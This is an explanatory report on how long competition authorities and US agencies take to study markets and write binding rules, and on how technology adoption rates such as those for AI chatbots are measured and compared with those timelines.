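# How long regulators take to find facts and write rules, compared with how fast digital technologies spread

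## The stages of a regulatory inquiry and the ways to measure adoption

Governments usually study a market before they regulate it. A competition authority, or a financial or communications regulator, collects documents and data from companies, publishes its findings, and may then propose binding rules. This takes months or longer, and digital technologies keep spreading in the meantime. In June 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, raised this problem about his own agency's study of AI chatbots. He did not want to report on "an industry that basically doesn't bear the shape that it bore" when the study began, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

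Whether regulators are slow relative to a technology depends partly on how both are measured. A regulator's time is the gap between two dated events, so it depends on which events are chosen. A technology's spread is a percentage that depends on who is counted and what counts as use.

### From choosing a topic to the first day of duty

The most common kind of inquiry is the market study, in which a competition authority examines how a whole market works without accusing any one firm of an offence. The European Commission runs sector inquiries, in which it has the legal power to demand information from firms. The FTC runs 6(b) studies, named after the section of its founding act that lets it order companies to answer questions. Other countries use other names, but authorities follow broadly the same process, according to the OECD's *Guide on Market Studies for Competition Authorities* (2018),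 which the OECD secretariat compiled from its members' experience.

An inquiry starts before outsiders can see it. Staff find topics in consumer complaints, merger reviews or academic work, and in some countries the government can order a study. Staff may also take a preliminary look before a full study. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), for example, sometimes runs a "market review", in which it cannot compel answers and has no legal deadline. It spent one month on such a review in 2022 before opening its full study of road fuel, according to its *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025).

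Formally opening an inquiry has legal effect in some countries but is little more than a press release in others. In the UK, the CMA publishes a market study notice, which starts a 12-month statutory time limit and activates its power to demand information (CMA guidance, 2026).

Regulators then ask firms for information. Several authorities can make their questions compulsory, and according to the OECD guide they generally do so when voluntary requests have failed or would be impractical. Some can penalise a firm that refuses to answer, while others must first go to court. The responses can be very large. Express Scripts, one of the companies that manage prescription drug benefits in the US, says it produced 3.3 million pages and 769 million rows of data in response to a single FTC order. The figures come from an interested party, since the company gave them in its lawsuit against the agency.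 *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025), by BIAC, the business lobby at the OECD, repeats them.

Analysis overlaps with evidence collection. The OECD guide describes teams that keep revising their plans and data requests as they come to understand the sector. The CMA's case team holds an internal "state of play" discussion towards the end of evidence gathering, where it decides which lines of analysis to keep, change or drop. The CMA then usually publishes an interim report and invites comments. The final report sets out the findings and any action the authority proposes.

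Many inquiries stop there, and no firm has to do anything. A later OECD paper notes that the impact of market studies often depends on others acting on them. After a market study, the CMA can make recommendations to the government, which has promised to respond within 90 days, but it cannot impose remedies. To do that, it must open a market investigation, which may last 18 months, or 24 with an extension. It then has six months, extendable by four, to put remedies in place. Including the 12 months for the study and both extensions, the limits allow 46 months in all. The CMA considers even the three years before remedies too long in nearly all cases, and its *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) welcomes a government proposal to replace the two steps with one.

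Other inquiries lead to a new law or to a rulemaking, the procedure by which a US agency proposes a binding rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. An agency can do this only where Congress has already given it authority; otherwise it must wait for a statute. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the usual order:

1. The agency lists the planned rule in the Unified Agenda, a public list that the government updates every spring and fall. It may also publish an advance notice asking for early comments.
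2. It publishes the proposed rule. For a significant rule, a White House office known as OIRA can review the draft first.
3. The public comments, generally for 30 to 60 days, though complex rules may get 180 or more. If the comments raise major new issues, the agency may publish a second proposal and take comments again.
4. OIRA reviews significant rules again, and the agency publishes the final rule.
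5. The rule takes effect, normally at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for major rules.

A final rule can take effect before anyone has to comply with it, if it sets a later compliance date. Opponents can also challenge the rule in court, and a judge may suspend it or strike it down, which can delay the duty to comply or prevent it from ever starting.

### Three clocks for one inquiry

Suppose an agency publicly opens a study in July 2030 and issues its final report in January 2032. It proposes a rule in October 2032, publishes the final rule in January 2034, and gives firms until January 2035 to comply. A careful researcher might measure the length of this process in any of the three ways below.

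| Measure | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the rulemaking | Proposed rule, October 2032 | Final rule, January 2034 | 15 |
| Fact-finding time | Public opening, July 2030 | Final report, January 2032 | 18 |
| Time to first duty | Public opening, July 2030 | First day firms must obey, January 2035 | 54 |

Both figures are correct, so a supporter of the agency could quote the 15 months to show that it was quick, and a critic could quote the 54. Fact-finding time and time to first duty both start at the public opening, because anyone can look up that date. Both therefore leave out the preparatory work, which can be long. In a 2009 review of rulemaking by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, agency officials said that the initial work on a rule was "of indeterminate length" and sometimes a major part of the whole.

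For significant rules between fiscal years 1995 and 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration took a median of two and a half years from formally starting a rulemaking to publishing the final rule, according to GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking*. But for a quarter of the rules that Congress had ordered, the agency took at least five years to start. Counting from Congress's order would at least triple the measured time for those rules, if they then moved at the median pace.

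Researchers who want a uniform start date often use a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda. *What Regulatory Ossification?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, uses this date for 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and reports a median of 401 days to final publication. The paper acknowledges that work may begin before the listing, and it deliberately excludes lawsuits. Its sample includes 22 rules that agencies issued in final form before any listing; without these, the median rises to 440 days. Another weakness of this start date is that agencies had made no earlier "proposed rule" entry in the agenda for about a quarter of proposed rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda*.

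The end date of an inquiry can also be unclear. The FTC opened its study of drug benefit managers in June 2022 and released an interim staff report in July 2024. Counting the interim report as the end gives a duration of 25 months. But in November 2025 the business lobby's note still described the study as ongoing, which makes the duration at least 41 months. Statisticians call an unfinished or abandoned proceeding a censored case, because its full duration is unknown. Leaving such cases out of an average makes regulators look faster than they are, since the slowest inquiries are the most likely to be unfinished.

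Even the last step has this ambiguity. The 60-day delay before a major rule takes effect should run from its official publication, but GAO found in 2026 that the US health department sometimes counts from the day a version goes on public display. A few weeks matter little compared with a wait of several years, but they matter more for a rule that an agency issues in a hurry.

### What an adoption rate counts

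An adoption rate is the share of a given population that uses a technology on a given date, under a given definition of use. The population, date and definition can all vary, and headlines often leave out at least one of them.

Measured adoption depends heavily on how a survey defines use. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that, of 5,512 people surveyed, 63.5% had used generative AI at some point, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it in the week before the survey. The share who have ever used a tool can fall only if the population changes, because it still counts people who tried the tool once and gave up. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 74% of public-sector workers in several countries had used some form of AI in their job but only 63% still did, so roughly one in seven of those who had tried it had stopped.

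The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. A Europe-wide survey of working conditions asked about tools that simplify complex mental tasks or make recommendations, which could include software that isn't generative AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) still uses this question because it is the most direct one available across countries, but warns that it doesn't capture frequency or depth of use. Somebody who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as somebody who works with it all day.

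Measured adoption also depends on the population counted. In February 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 12% of American adults had used ChatGPT for a work task, compared with 20% of employed adults. The gap comes entirely from whether the denominator includes retired and jobless people. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites these figures, now far out of date as a measure of use, to check its own estimates. Those estimates count households and rely on browsing from home computers, so they miss phones and office machines and are probably too low.

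Counting firms gives yet another number. A company can count as an adopter when only a handful of its staff use a tool, and a company that has bought nothing may employ many people who use free chatbots on their own. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that adoption was concentrated in larger firms and that, among customers of OpenAI's business product, intensity of use varied considerably between groups of workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* compared workers' answers with official figures on enterprises across 303 combinations of industry and country and found a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence that an industry high on one measure tends to be high on the other, but the percentages are not interchangeable, because two measures can be closely correlated and still differ in level.

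The United States is a rich country with good internet access, so its adoption rates will usually be higher than the world's. The relevant rate for judging a regulator is the one for the population its rules protect.

Finally, to say how long a technology took to reach some level of adoption, one has to choose a start date, or year zero. Adoption rates plotted against time form an adoption curve, which is often S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as the last holdouts decide. Pew's survey of February 2024 also found that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, 15 months after OpenAI released it in November 2022. But developers could already pay to build on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that also wrote fluent text, in 2020. Counting from then, it took more than three years to reach the same level of use. The 2022 date suits the chatbot as a consumer product, while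 2020 is a better start for the underlying technology, since regulators could in principle have begun to study it then.

### When oversight capacity arrives

A government may still be unable to oversee a technology after finishing a study or even passing a rule. Oversight capacity here means having all of the following: the power to demand information, staff who can test systems, binding duties on firms, and means of enforcement. Governments seldom acquire all four at once.

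In the UK, the Enterprise Act 2002 created market investigations with power to impose remedies, but officials had no statutory power to demand information in the shorter, ordinary market study until 2013. For about a decade, they depended on firms' goodwill for information in those studies. A legislature can create a power in a day, but an agency then has to recruit people who know how to use it. The OECD guide notes that outside experts can supply knowledge of a sector without tying up an authority's own staff, though the authority then learns less itself.

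In the United States, the stages of chatbot regulation have come out of order. In September 2025 the FTC opened its 6(b) study of chatbots, for which it ordered companies to answer questions. By June 2026 the study was unfinished, but at least seven states had enacted duties on how chatbots deal with minors. The FTC was meanwhile enforcing an old general prohibition on deceptive claims, for example against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", so it could act before Congress had written any chatbot-specific duty. In September ABC News reported in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), citing a source, that the agency had also begun a broad investigation of AI safety. Unlike a 6(b) study, which ends in a report, an investigation of particular firms can lead to a case against them.

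### Putting the two on one calendar

Inquiries are measured in months and adoption in percentages of users, so the two can be compared only by date. For any inquiry, one can ask how widespread the technology was on the day the inquiry opened, the day the final report came out, and the day a firm first had to comply.

If 8% of adults used the technology weekly when the invented agency opened its study in July 2030, 22% when the report appeared, and 60% when the duty began, the rule would have reached a market in which most people already had habits and many firms had built products. If use had instead grown from 3% to 4% to 7% over the same dates, the same 54 months would have done little harm, and the long study might have been worth having. Showing that a regulator was late therefore requires both the dates of the inquiry and the adoption curve.

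The comparison holds only if the definition of use stays the same at all three dates. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* reports an "ever used" rate of 63.5% and a "last week" rate of 37.4%. A researcher who took the first rate for the opening and the second for the first duty would record a fall in use even though nobody's behaviour had changed. The population measured should also fit the rule. Weekly use among adults is a sensible measure for a duty that protects consumers, while a duty on businesses that deploy a technology should be compared with the share of firms using it.

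## How long market studies and sector inquiries take

Competition authorities take about a year on average to complete a market study, according to a survey by the International Competition Network, the *Market Studies Project Report* (2009). Later evidence is patchier, but it suggests that a year is still a reasonable guess for an ordinary study and that a broad inquiry into a digital market can easily take twice as long.

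### The 2009 survey

Market studies took around 12 months on average in the ICN survey, based on 137 studies from the 23 authorities that gave durations. The survey covers 38 authorities that conduct market studies. ICN asked each to list the studies it had completed in the previous three years, and 27 listed a total of 195.

Some authorities finished studies within four months, while others took up to four years. One authority's studies ranged from one month to 30 months. Average study length ranged from 3 to 33 months across the 23 authorities. Ten averaged nine months or less, eight averaged 11 to 15 months, and five averaged 20 months or more. A few authorities took a similar amount of time over every study, such as four to six months, but most were less consistent.

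ICN warned that these figures may be less reliable than the rest of its survey. Fewer authorities supplied them, and some listed one study while others listed 20. ICN also couldn't always tell whether a study was separate from an enforcement case. It added that duration gives only a partial picture, because an authority can shorten a study by assigning more people to it. The largest teams had 15 to 25 full-time staff, and the smallest had one person, who in some authorities also handled cases.

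Another problem is that ICN asked only about completed studies, so the average leaves out those still under way. An authority that began conducting market studies two years before the survey could not have listed one that took three years. Market studies were new to many respondents, so the true average was probably somewhat longer than 12 months. This may also explain part of the one pattern ICN thought it could see, slightly shorter studies in countries with newer competition regimes.

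Most of the studies concerned markets that change slowly. Financial services had the most, with 24, followed by transport with 15, while e-commerce had only four. When ICN asked how authorities choose markets to study, only four of 37 said they considered the product's life cycle, which ranked last of 19 factors. We can therefore learn little from the 12-month average about how long it takes to study a product that changes during the study.

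### Newer figures

ICN's *Market Studies Information Store* (2020), a later public list of its members' studies, doesn't provide a usable new average duration. Many entries leave the duration blank, and others aren't studies in the usual sense, such as the FTC's one-day workshop on non-compete clauses and two-day hearing on algorithms and artificial intelligence. Among the full studies listed, a Swedish study of veterinary care took 12 months and an FTC project on occupational licensing took about 18.

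The list also gives 16 months for a CMA study of care homes, but that figure seems to include some of the follow-up work. The CMA opened the study in December 2016 and published its final report in November 2017, within its 12-month limit. The list gives March 2018 as the end date.

*Études de marché et autres outils d'analyse de marché*, May's 2025 background note for the OECD's competition committee, reports that a typical study takes at least six months and sometimes as many as 24, and that most in-depth studies take a year or more. This fits the 2009 survey, but the figures come from a handbook that the ICN published in 2016, so they can't show whether studies have become faster or slower since.

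Inquiries into digital markets with known dates give a more direct check. The six in the table are examples and not a representative sample.

| Inquiry | Opened | Reported | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, AI foundation models | May 2023 | September 2023 (first report) | 4 |
| French competition authority, generative AI | February 2024 | June 2024 | 4 |
| CMA, price comparison tools | September 2016 | September 2017 | 12 |
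| European Commission, internet-connected consumer devices | July 2020 | January 2022 | 18 |
| European Commission, e-commerce | May 2015 | May 2017 | 24 |
| Australian competition authority, digital platforms | February 2020 | March 2025 | 61 |

The average of these six is about 20 months, but without the Australian inquiry it falls to 12. The Australian government had asked for a report every six months, and the authority produced nine interim reports before the final one. The inquiry as a whole was the slowest of the six, but Australia would be among the quickest if each interim report counted as a separate study. The two AI inquiries were quick, but they were early surveys of a young market. The CMA published two further reports on foundation models in April 2024, 11 months after it started its inquiry.

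### The European Commission's seven sector inquiries

In a November 2025 note to the OECD on its market analysis tools, the European Commission said it had carried out seven sector inquiries since its current powers took effect in May 2004. They covered media, retail banking, business insurance, energy, pharmaceuticals, e-commerce and internet-connected consumer devices. The Commission said inquiries typically take 18 to 24 months. According to a 2015 OECD study cited by BIAC, the business lobby at the OECD, the Commission usually aims to finish in 6 to 18 months. If both figures are right, a typical inquiry has taken at least as long as the upper limit of that target.

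Gathering information can take over a year, depending on how complex the sector is and how quickly firms respond. The Commission then usually publishes a preliminary report, although the law doesn't require one, and invites comments for 6 to 12 weeks. After that it writes the final report. It cannot impose remedies at the end of an inquiry, so any new duty needs a separate law or decision.

The Commission opened its e-commerce inquiry on the same day it launched a wider strategy for digital trade in the EU. It wanted to find out whether companies were using contracts to prevent cross-border online sales.

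| Step | Date | Months since opening |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 6 May 2015 | 0 |
| Early findings on geo-blocking | 18 March 2016 | 10 |
| Preliminary report | September 2016 | 16 |
| Final report | 10 May 2017 | 24 |
| Revised competition rules | 10 May 2022 | 84 |

Geo-blocking means refusing to sell to online customers, or redirecting them, because of the country they are in. The Commission released its findings on this practice more than a year before the inquiry's final report, in time to inform a regulation that legislators were already working on. That regulation has applied since December 2018, so firms first faced a related duty 43 months after the inquiry opened.

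The revised rules of 2022 determine which agreements between suppliers and distributors are exempt from the EU's general ban on anticompetitive agreements. They came exactly five years after the final report, but the Commission did not spend all that time working on them. The previous rules were due to expire in May 2022, and the Commission used the inquiry's findings in the scheduled review. A researcher could reasonably report 24, 43 or 84 months for this inquiry.

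### Studies with and without compulsory powers

Most authorities can force firms to answer questions. In the 2009 survey, 76% of those that responded could do so, and May believes the share has risen recently. The European Commission can choose between a sector inquiry and an ordinary market study. In a sector inquiry it can compel answers, inspect business premises and fine firms that give false information. In an ordinary market study it has to rely on cooperation.

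The European Commission relied on voluntary contributions to study competition in generative AI. It published a call for views in January 2024, to which about 120 contributors responded, then held a workshop and published the main points in a policy brief the same year. The e-commerce inquiry took at least twice as long, but the Commission collected evidence from nearly 1,900 companies and examined around 8,000 agreements.

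The call for views was also a much smaller project, so compulsory powers don't explain the whole difference. The Commission says its voluntary studies are typically narrower than sector inquiries and inform later enforcement less. In a voluntary study, a firm with something to hide can also choose which questions to answer, or stay silent. The Commission began its 2008 pharmaceutical inquiry with surprise inspections because it thought firms might conceal the documents it needed.

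Voluntary studies can still have large effects. Canada's Competition Bureau published a study of grocery retailing in 2023, before it could seek court orders for information. The study found that property controls, which restrict the use of land for rival stores, were keeping competitors out. According to the Bureau's summary for the OECD, the study prompted investigations and changes to the law, and Canada's largest grocer dropped its property controls nationwide.

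A regulator with compulsory powers can still finish a study quickly. The CMA, for example, completes its market studies within a year, though that may have more to do with its deadline than its powers.

### What deadlines change

Only two of the 38 authorities in the 2009 survey had to finish a study within a statutory time limit, and one of those said its limit changed every year. Another 31 set their own timetables. Few published them, and nearly all could change them. One authority told ICN that without a clear plan and timeframe, a study "may languish" while enforcement work takes priority.

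Authorities without a statutory time limit often finish in reasonable time. In the survey, 18 of the 23 authorities that gave durations reported averages of 15 months or less, and at least 16 of those 18 had no statutory limit. Too few authorities had a limit to tell what effect it has.

BIAC is more worried that inquiries will drag on. Its main example is Canada's inquiry into the petroleum industry, which ran from 1973 to 1986. It also criticises the FTC's study of drug benefit managers, which had no fixed deadline. BIAC chose these cases to support its argument, and the Canadian inquiry lasted far longer than any in the 2009 survey. BIAC considers that inquiry a significant reason why Canada repealed its formal market study powers in the mid-1980s. Parliament restored such powers only in December 2023, and it limited studies to 18 months, with extensions of up to three months if the minister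 approves.

The UK has a shorter limit of 12 months. The CMA's studies of price comparison tools and online advertising each took almost exactly that long, which suggests that a deadline can become a target. The limit doesn't cover the market investigation that the CMA must open before it can impose remedies. The government's proposal to merge the two steps would mainly shorten the wait for remedies and would not necessarily speed up the fact-finding.

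The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". When the Commission investigates whether to designate a company, it must try to reach preliminary findings within 6 months and finish within 12. It concluded several such investigations in 2024. Its sector inquiries typically take 18 to 24 months, but they examine how competition works across a whole sector, a much larger question than whether one company's service meets the conditions for designation.

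Hungary's authority can run accelerated sector inquiries, in which it must prepare a draft report within 30 days. It can still run ordinary inquiries, which have no set deadline, for questions that take longer than a month to answer.

### When findings go out of date

A market study describes the market as it was when firms answered the questions. If an authority sends its first questions in the second month of a 24-month inquiry, the answers will be 22 months old when the final report appears, and any annual sales figures in them will be older still. A longer consultation makes the report fairer and more accurate, but the evidence is older by the time it is published.

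ICN asked authorities to name their least successful studies and explain what had gone wrong. Some answered that the problem had shrunk before they published, that the findings had come too late to influence the debate, or that the study had taken too long. But by far the most common answer, given 17 times, was that nobody had implemented the recommendations. The OECD study that BIAC cites gave lateness more weight, and included the risk of findings becoming obsolete as a reason for the Commission to finish within 18 months.

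How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on its subject. A ranking of the leading AI chatbots would be out of date much sooner than a study of how drug companies use patents. In 2009 the European Commission reported, after a sector inquiry, that drug companies were using patents and payments to rivals to delay cheaper generic medicines. Between 2018 and 2022 European authorities adopted 26 antitrust decisions in the pharmaceutical sector, with fines of over €780 million. BIAC sees a direct link between the inquiry and these decisions. Other causes surely contributed after so many years, but the analysis could still be useful because patents last for up to 20 years and the incentive to extend them had not changed.

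Authorities can reduce the problem by publishing in parts, as the Commission did with geo-blocking. Australia's authority reported every six months, which also allowed it to return to a subject. It covered general search services in October 2021 and again in September 2024. Austria's authority is setting up continuous monitoring of prices, concentration and other indicators across many sectors, which should show it where a full inquiry is worthwhile. However, May warns that firms might tire of repeated studies and stop cooperating voluntarily.

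A late report can still leave an authority better prepared. Thirty of the 36 authorities that answered the question told ICN they had used information from market studies in their enforcement work. Authorities recorded competition enforcement as an outcome of 55 of the 195 studies, although some of those studies may have been part of an enforcement case from the start. They also ranked building their own knowledge as the second most important benefit of market studies, just behind identifying and fixing market failures.

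The Commission says its e-commerce inquiry paved the way for decisions against the electronics makers Asus, Philips, Pioneer and Denon & Marantz, and the clothing company Guess. Old evidence is less of a problem for cases like these than for recommendations. The Commission opens a separate case against each company and has to prove the infringement there, so it only needs the inquiry to show where to look.

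Studies do not always bring this benefit. The Commission acknowledges that its inquiries into retail banking and business insurance had little chance of leading to enforcement cases. Nearly half of the authorities in the 2009 survey sometimes hired outsiders to do studies, which limits what their own staff learn. Some lawyers also complained that authorities were conducting studies instead of enforcing the law. If an authority already suspects a particular firm, studying the whole sector first could delay the case by a year or two.

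## How long US agencies take to write binding rules

Once a US agency has decided to regulate, it usually takes one to four years to write a binding rule. The range is this wide because researchers have counted different kinds of rules, measured from different starting points and averaged the results differently. A small share of rules take more than a decade.

### The main counts

Across 361 major rules, the Cato Institute found a median of 401 days, about 13 months, from first listing in the Unified Agenda to publication. Agencies finished 167 of the rules in less than a year, but 34 took between five and ten years and six took more than ten. The median rule took just over a year at the agency that runs Medicare and two and a half years at the air pollution office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace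 safety, issued only four major rules in the decade, and they took ten years on average.

*Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stronger regulation, gives a much higher figure from the same agenda. It found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, those that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The average was 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 for those finished in early 2016. Rules that began with an advance notice averaged 4.4 years, but the notice may not cause the delay. In Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), the Berkeley law professor Dan Farber pointed out that agencies may issue advance notices for rules that are already complicated or contentious.

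For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) randomly chose 16 significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, and asked officials when work on each had begun. The rules took just over four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The start dates are the agencies' best estimates, and GAO warned that its sample did not represent all rules, of which agencies issued more than 7,000 in that period.

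Two academic studies measure from a later point, when the agency publishes its proposed rule. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) timed rules that the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife, proposed between 1950 and 1990. The department finished about 90% of them within a year before 1976, and about 65% from 1976 on. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2008, Virginia Law Review) used agenda entries from 1983 to 2003 to calculate average completion times for ten agencies. The averages ranged from 244 days at the Commerce Department to 761 at the health department, and nine of the ten were under two years.

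| Count | Rules timed | Clock starts | Result | Abandoned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First agenda listing | Median 1.1 years | Removed |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | First agenda listing | Mean 2.4 years | Left out |
| GAO | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | Agency's estimate of when work began | Mean just over 4 years | Left out |
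| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department rules, 1950–1990 | Proposed rule | 90% within a year before 1976, 65% after | Left out of timings, counted separately |
| O’Connell | Rules of ten agencies, 1983–2003 | Proposed rule | Means of 0.7 to 2.1 years | Left out of timings, counted separately |

All five therefore measure how long a rule takes if the agency finishes it. At the Interior Department, roughly one proposal in nine never became a final rule. Yackee and Yackee could have included these using standard methods for censored cases, but agencies seldom report when they gave up on a rule. O'Connell found that cabinet departments withdrew the most unfinished rules in 1995, 2001 and 2002, after party control changed, first in Congress and then in the White House. A slow rule is more likely to be unfinished when control changes, and if the new leadership drops it, the averages leave it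 out.

### Mean and median

Cato and Public Citizen used the same agenda and looked at rules with large economic effects, yet one figure is more than twice the other. This is partly because Cato reported the median, or middle, time, while Public Citizen reported the mean, or average.

Take five invented rules, with durations in months. In the second row, the last rule gets stuck for ten more years.

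| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No very long rule | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| One very long rule | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 138 | 38 | 14 |

The one stuck rule raises the mean from 14 months to 38, which is longer than four of the five rules took. The median stays at 14 because the middle rule is the same.

The Regulatory Review's *Does Extending a Comment Period Equal Regulatory Delay?* identifies 88 rules in the Cato sample for which agencies extended the public comment period. These rules took a median of 795 days, but one that took more than 16 years raised the mean to 1,133. The other rules in the sample had a median of 351 days. An extra month or two for comments can't explain a gap of more than a year, and the article treats extensions as a sign that a rule was already controversial or expensive.

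The median is the better guide to how long an ordinary rule will take, while the mean is more useful for estimating the total delay across all rules. Neither measures the chance of a very long wait. In the Cato sample, about 11% of rules took more than five years.

The average for a year also depends on which old rules agencies finish that year. In 2016 OSHA completed a rule on silica dust that had taken more than 19 years. If agencies had finished 50 economically significant rules that year, the silica rule would have raised the average by about four months. Agencies also tend to finish more rules in the last months of a presidency, so part of the rise that Public Citizen found in 2015 and 2016 may have come from agencies finishing old rules before President Obama left office.

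### When the clock starts

For most of the 16 rules in the GAO cases, writing the proposal took at least as long as everything after it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, took slightly over a year to complete a rule on mutual fund data, and about half a year of that came after the proposal. The Food and Drug Administration took 13 years to complete a rule on drug labels for physicians, and nearly five of those years came after the proposal.

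Counting from the proposal can therefore miss half or more of the process. Counting from the first agenda listing captures some of the earlier work, but rules issued before their first listing have negative durations, according to The Regulatory Review.

Some rules also have no proposal from which to measure the time taken. An agency can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, or a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage because the agency expects no objections. O'Connell found that agencies were using both more often. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* of 2026 reviews major rules that agencies issued this way between January 2013 and January 2025. Counts that match each final rule to a proposal generally leave out interim and direct final rules, which are some of the fastest binding rules the government makes.

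### Has rulemaking ossified?

Since about 1990, many US scholars of administrative law have argued that rulemaking has "ossified". They mean that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies take years to issue important rules, or avoid issuing them. They mostly blame the courts, which can strike down a rule if the agency has not explained it in detail or if the proposal did not give fair warning of the final version.

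Yackee and Yackee tested the claim that rulemaking ossified in the mid-1970s by comparing Interior Department rules from before and after that time. The department finished about 80% of the earlier rules within 200 days of proposing them, but only about 40% of the later ones. It still finished about 90% of the later rules within two years, and less than 1% of all the rules took five years or more. It completed 89% of its proposals in the earlier period and 88% in the later one.

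They also suggested that the extra time might have brought some benefit. The average final rule from the National Park Service, part of the department, grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a 1959 rule, the agency dealt with public comments by saying only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on a rule governing structures and signs in a Washington park.

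Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that this evidence did not undermine the theory. He first objected that it counted time only from the proposal. Courts expect a proposal to be nearly final, so agencies do most of the work before they publish it. He cited a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution that averaged four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. At the same ratio, an Interior Department rule that took two years from proposal to publication would have taken more than seven in all. This extrapolation is weak because a standard for toxic emissions needs far more preparation than a rule about signs in a park.

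Pierce's main objection, and the stronger one, was that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, about a hundred a year, while the study timed every Interior Department rule, including routine ones. But he acknowledged that nobody had systematically timed a large number of high-stakes rules, and that most studies of them covered only one or a few.

The Cato sample, published later, partly fills that gap, since all 361 rules were economically significant. Nearly half took less than a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that important rules as a group take many years. However, the $100 million threshold for economic significance measures the size of a rule's effect, not whether anyone opposed it, so an uncontroversial change to Medicare payments can easily qualify.

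O'Connell concluded from her data that the government was not "greatly ossified", but she cautioned that her figures can't show how many rules agencies would have written with less scrutiny, or whether the rules they did write were any good. She also thought that the growing use of procedures without prior public comment was a sign that the ordinary procedure was burdensome.

The evidence suggests that most rules are finished fairly quickly, but some agencies, above all OSHA, are very slow. Farber listed technical difficulty, legal procedure and political pressure as causes, but knew of no hard evidence on how much each one matters. He calculated that formal White House review took only 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules in the years he checked, but this excludes any time agencies may spend preparing for the review.

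A contested rule for a new technology will probably take closer to the 4.4-year average than to Cato's 13 months, because an agency that knows little about a subject is more likely to start with an advance notice.

### Financial and communications regulators

In O'Connell's data, the SEC averaged 331 days from proposal to final action, the second-fastest of the ten agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks and broadcasting, averaged 719 days. Both are independent commissions, and in the years she studied neither had to submit its rules for the White House review that slows other agencies, so that exemption can't explain why the SEC was faster. A February 2025 executive order ended the exemption for significant rules.

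The four SEC rules in the GAO sample took an average of just over a year from the start of work, compared with seven years for the four Food and Drug Administration rules. The SEC rules covered fairly narrow matters, such as fees for selling mutual fund shares and online forums for shareholders. A broader SEC rule can take much longer to have any effect. For example, the SEC ordered an audit trail for stock trades, but firms began reporting to it only years after the final rule.

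### The Federal Trade Commission's slower procedure

The FTC must follow a special procedure when it writes rules against unfair or deceptive practices under its general powers. Congress created this procedure in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 and added steps in 1980. The FTC must publish an advance notice and then a proposal with the exact text, alternatives and a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. Anyone can request an oral hearing before an independent officer, and the people affected may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. The hearing officer then writes a recommended decision. Until the FTC revised its rules of practice in 2021, its staff also had to write a report, and the public got at least 60 days to comment on the report and the recommended decision. Courts review the final rule under a special standard.

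*It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2015) compares the time from proposal to final rule under this procedure and the ordinary one. Seven rules under the special procedure averaged 5.57 years, and nine later amendments to FTC rules averaged 5.26. Two of the seven, on consumer credit and used cars, each took almost nine years. The staff gathered about 500,000 pages of evidence for the credit rule.

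Congress has sometimes told the FTC to write a particular rule and let it use the ordinary procedure. Nine such rules took between 64 and 375 days. The FTC wrote its children's online privacy rule in 190 days and its financial privacy rule in 84. It received 64,000 comments on changes to its telemarketing rule in 2002 and still finished in 364 days.

The procedure doesn't explain the whole difference. When Congress orders a rule, it has already decided that one is necessary and often settled much of the content. The FTC was also slowing down before 1975. It took 163 days to write a cigarette rule in 1964, but more than four years to write each of two rules it finished in 1975. But the first two rules under the special procedure took only 1.8 and 2.4 years, and the longest ones were still unfinished when Congress added steps in 1980.

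Lubbers, unusually, also timed rules that the FTC abandoned. Six proceedings, on subjects such as hearing aids, health spas and food advertising, lasted at least 8.66 years on average and produced no rule. The FTC never published a notice that it had stopped work on four of them. Including these six with the seven completed rules raises the average from 5.6 years to about seven.

Between 1980 and 2015, the FTC started only one new rule under this procedure, and it grew out of an existing rule. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that the FTC has since promised several new rules and changed parts of the procedure, and it worries that the changes may make the procedure less fair. Unless Congress grants another exemption, the FTC would have to use this procedure for any new rule against deceptive uses of a technology.

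### Missed statutory deadlines

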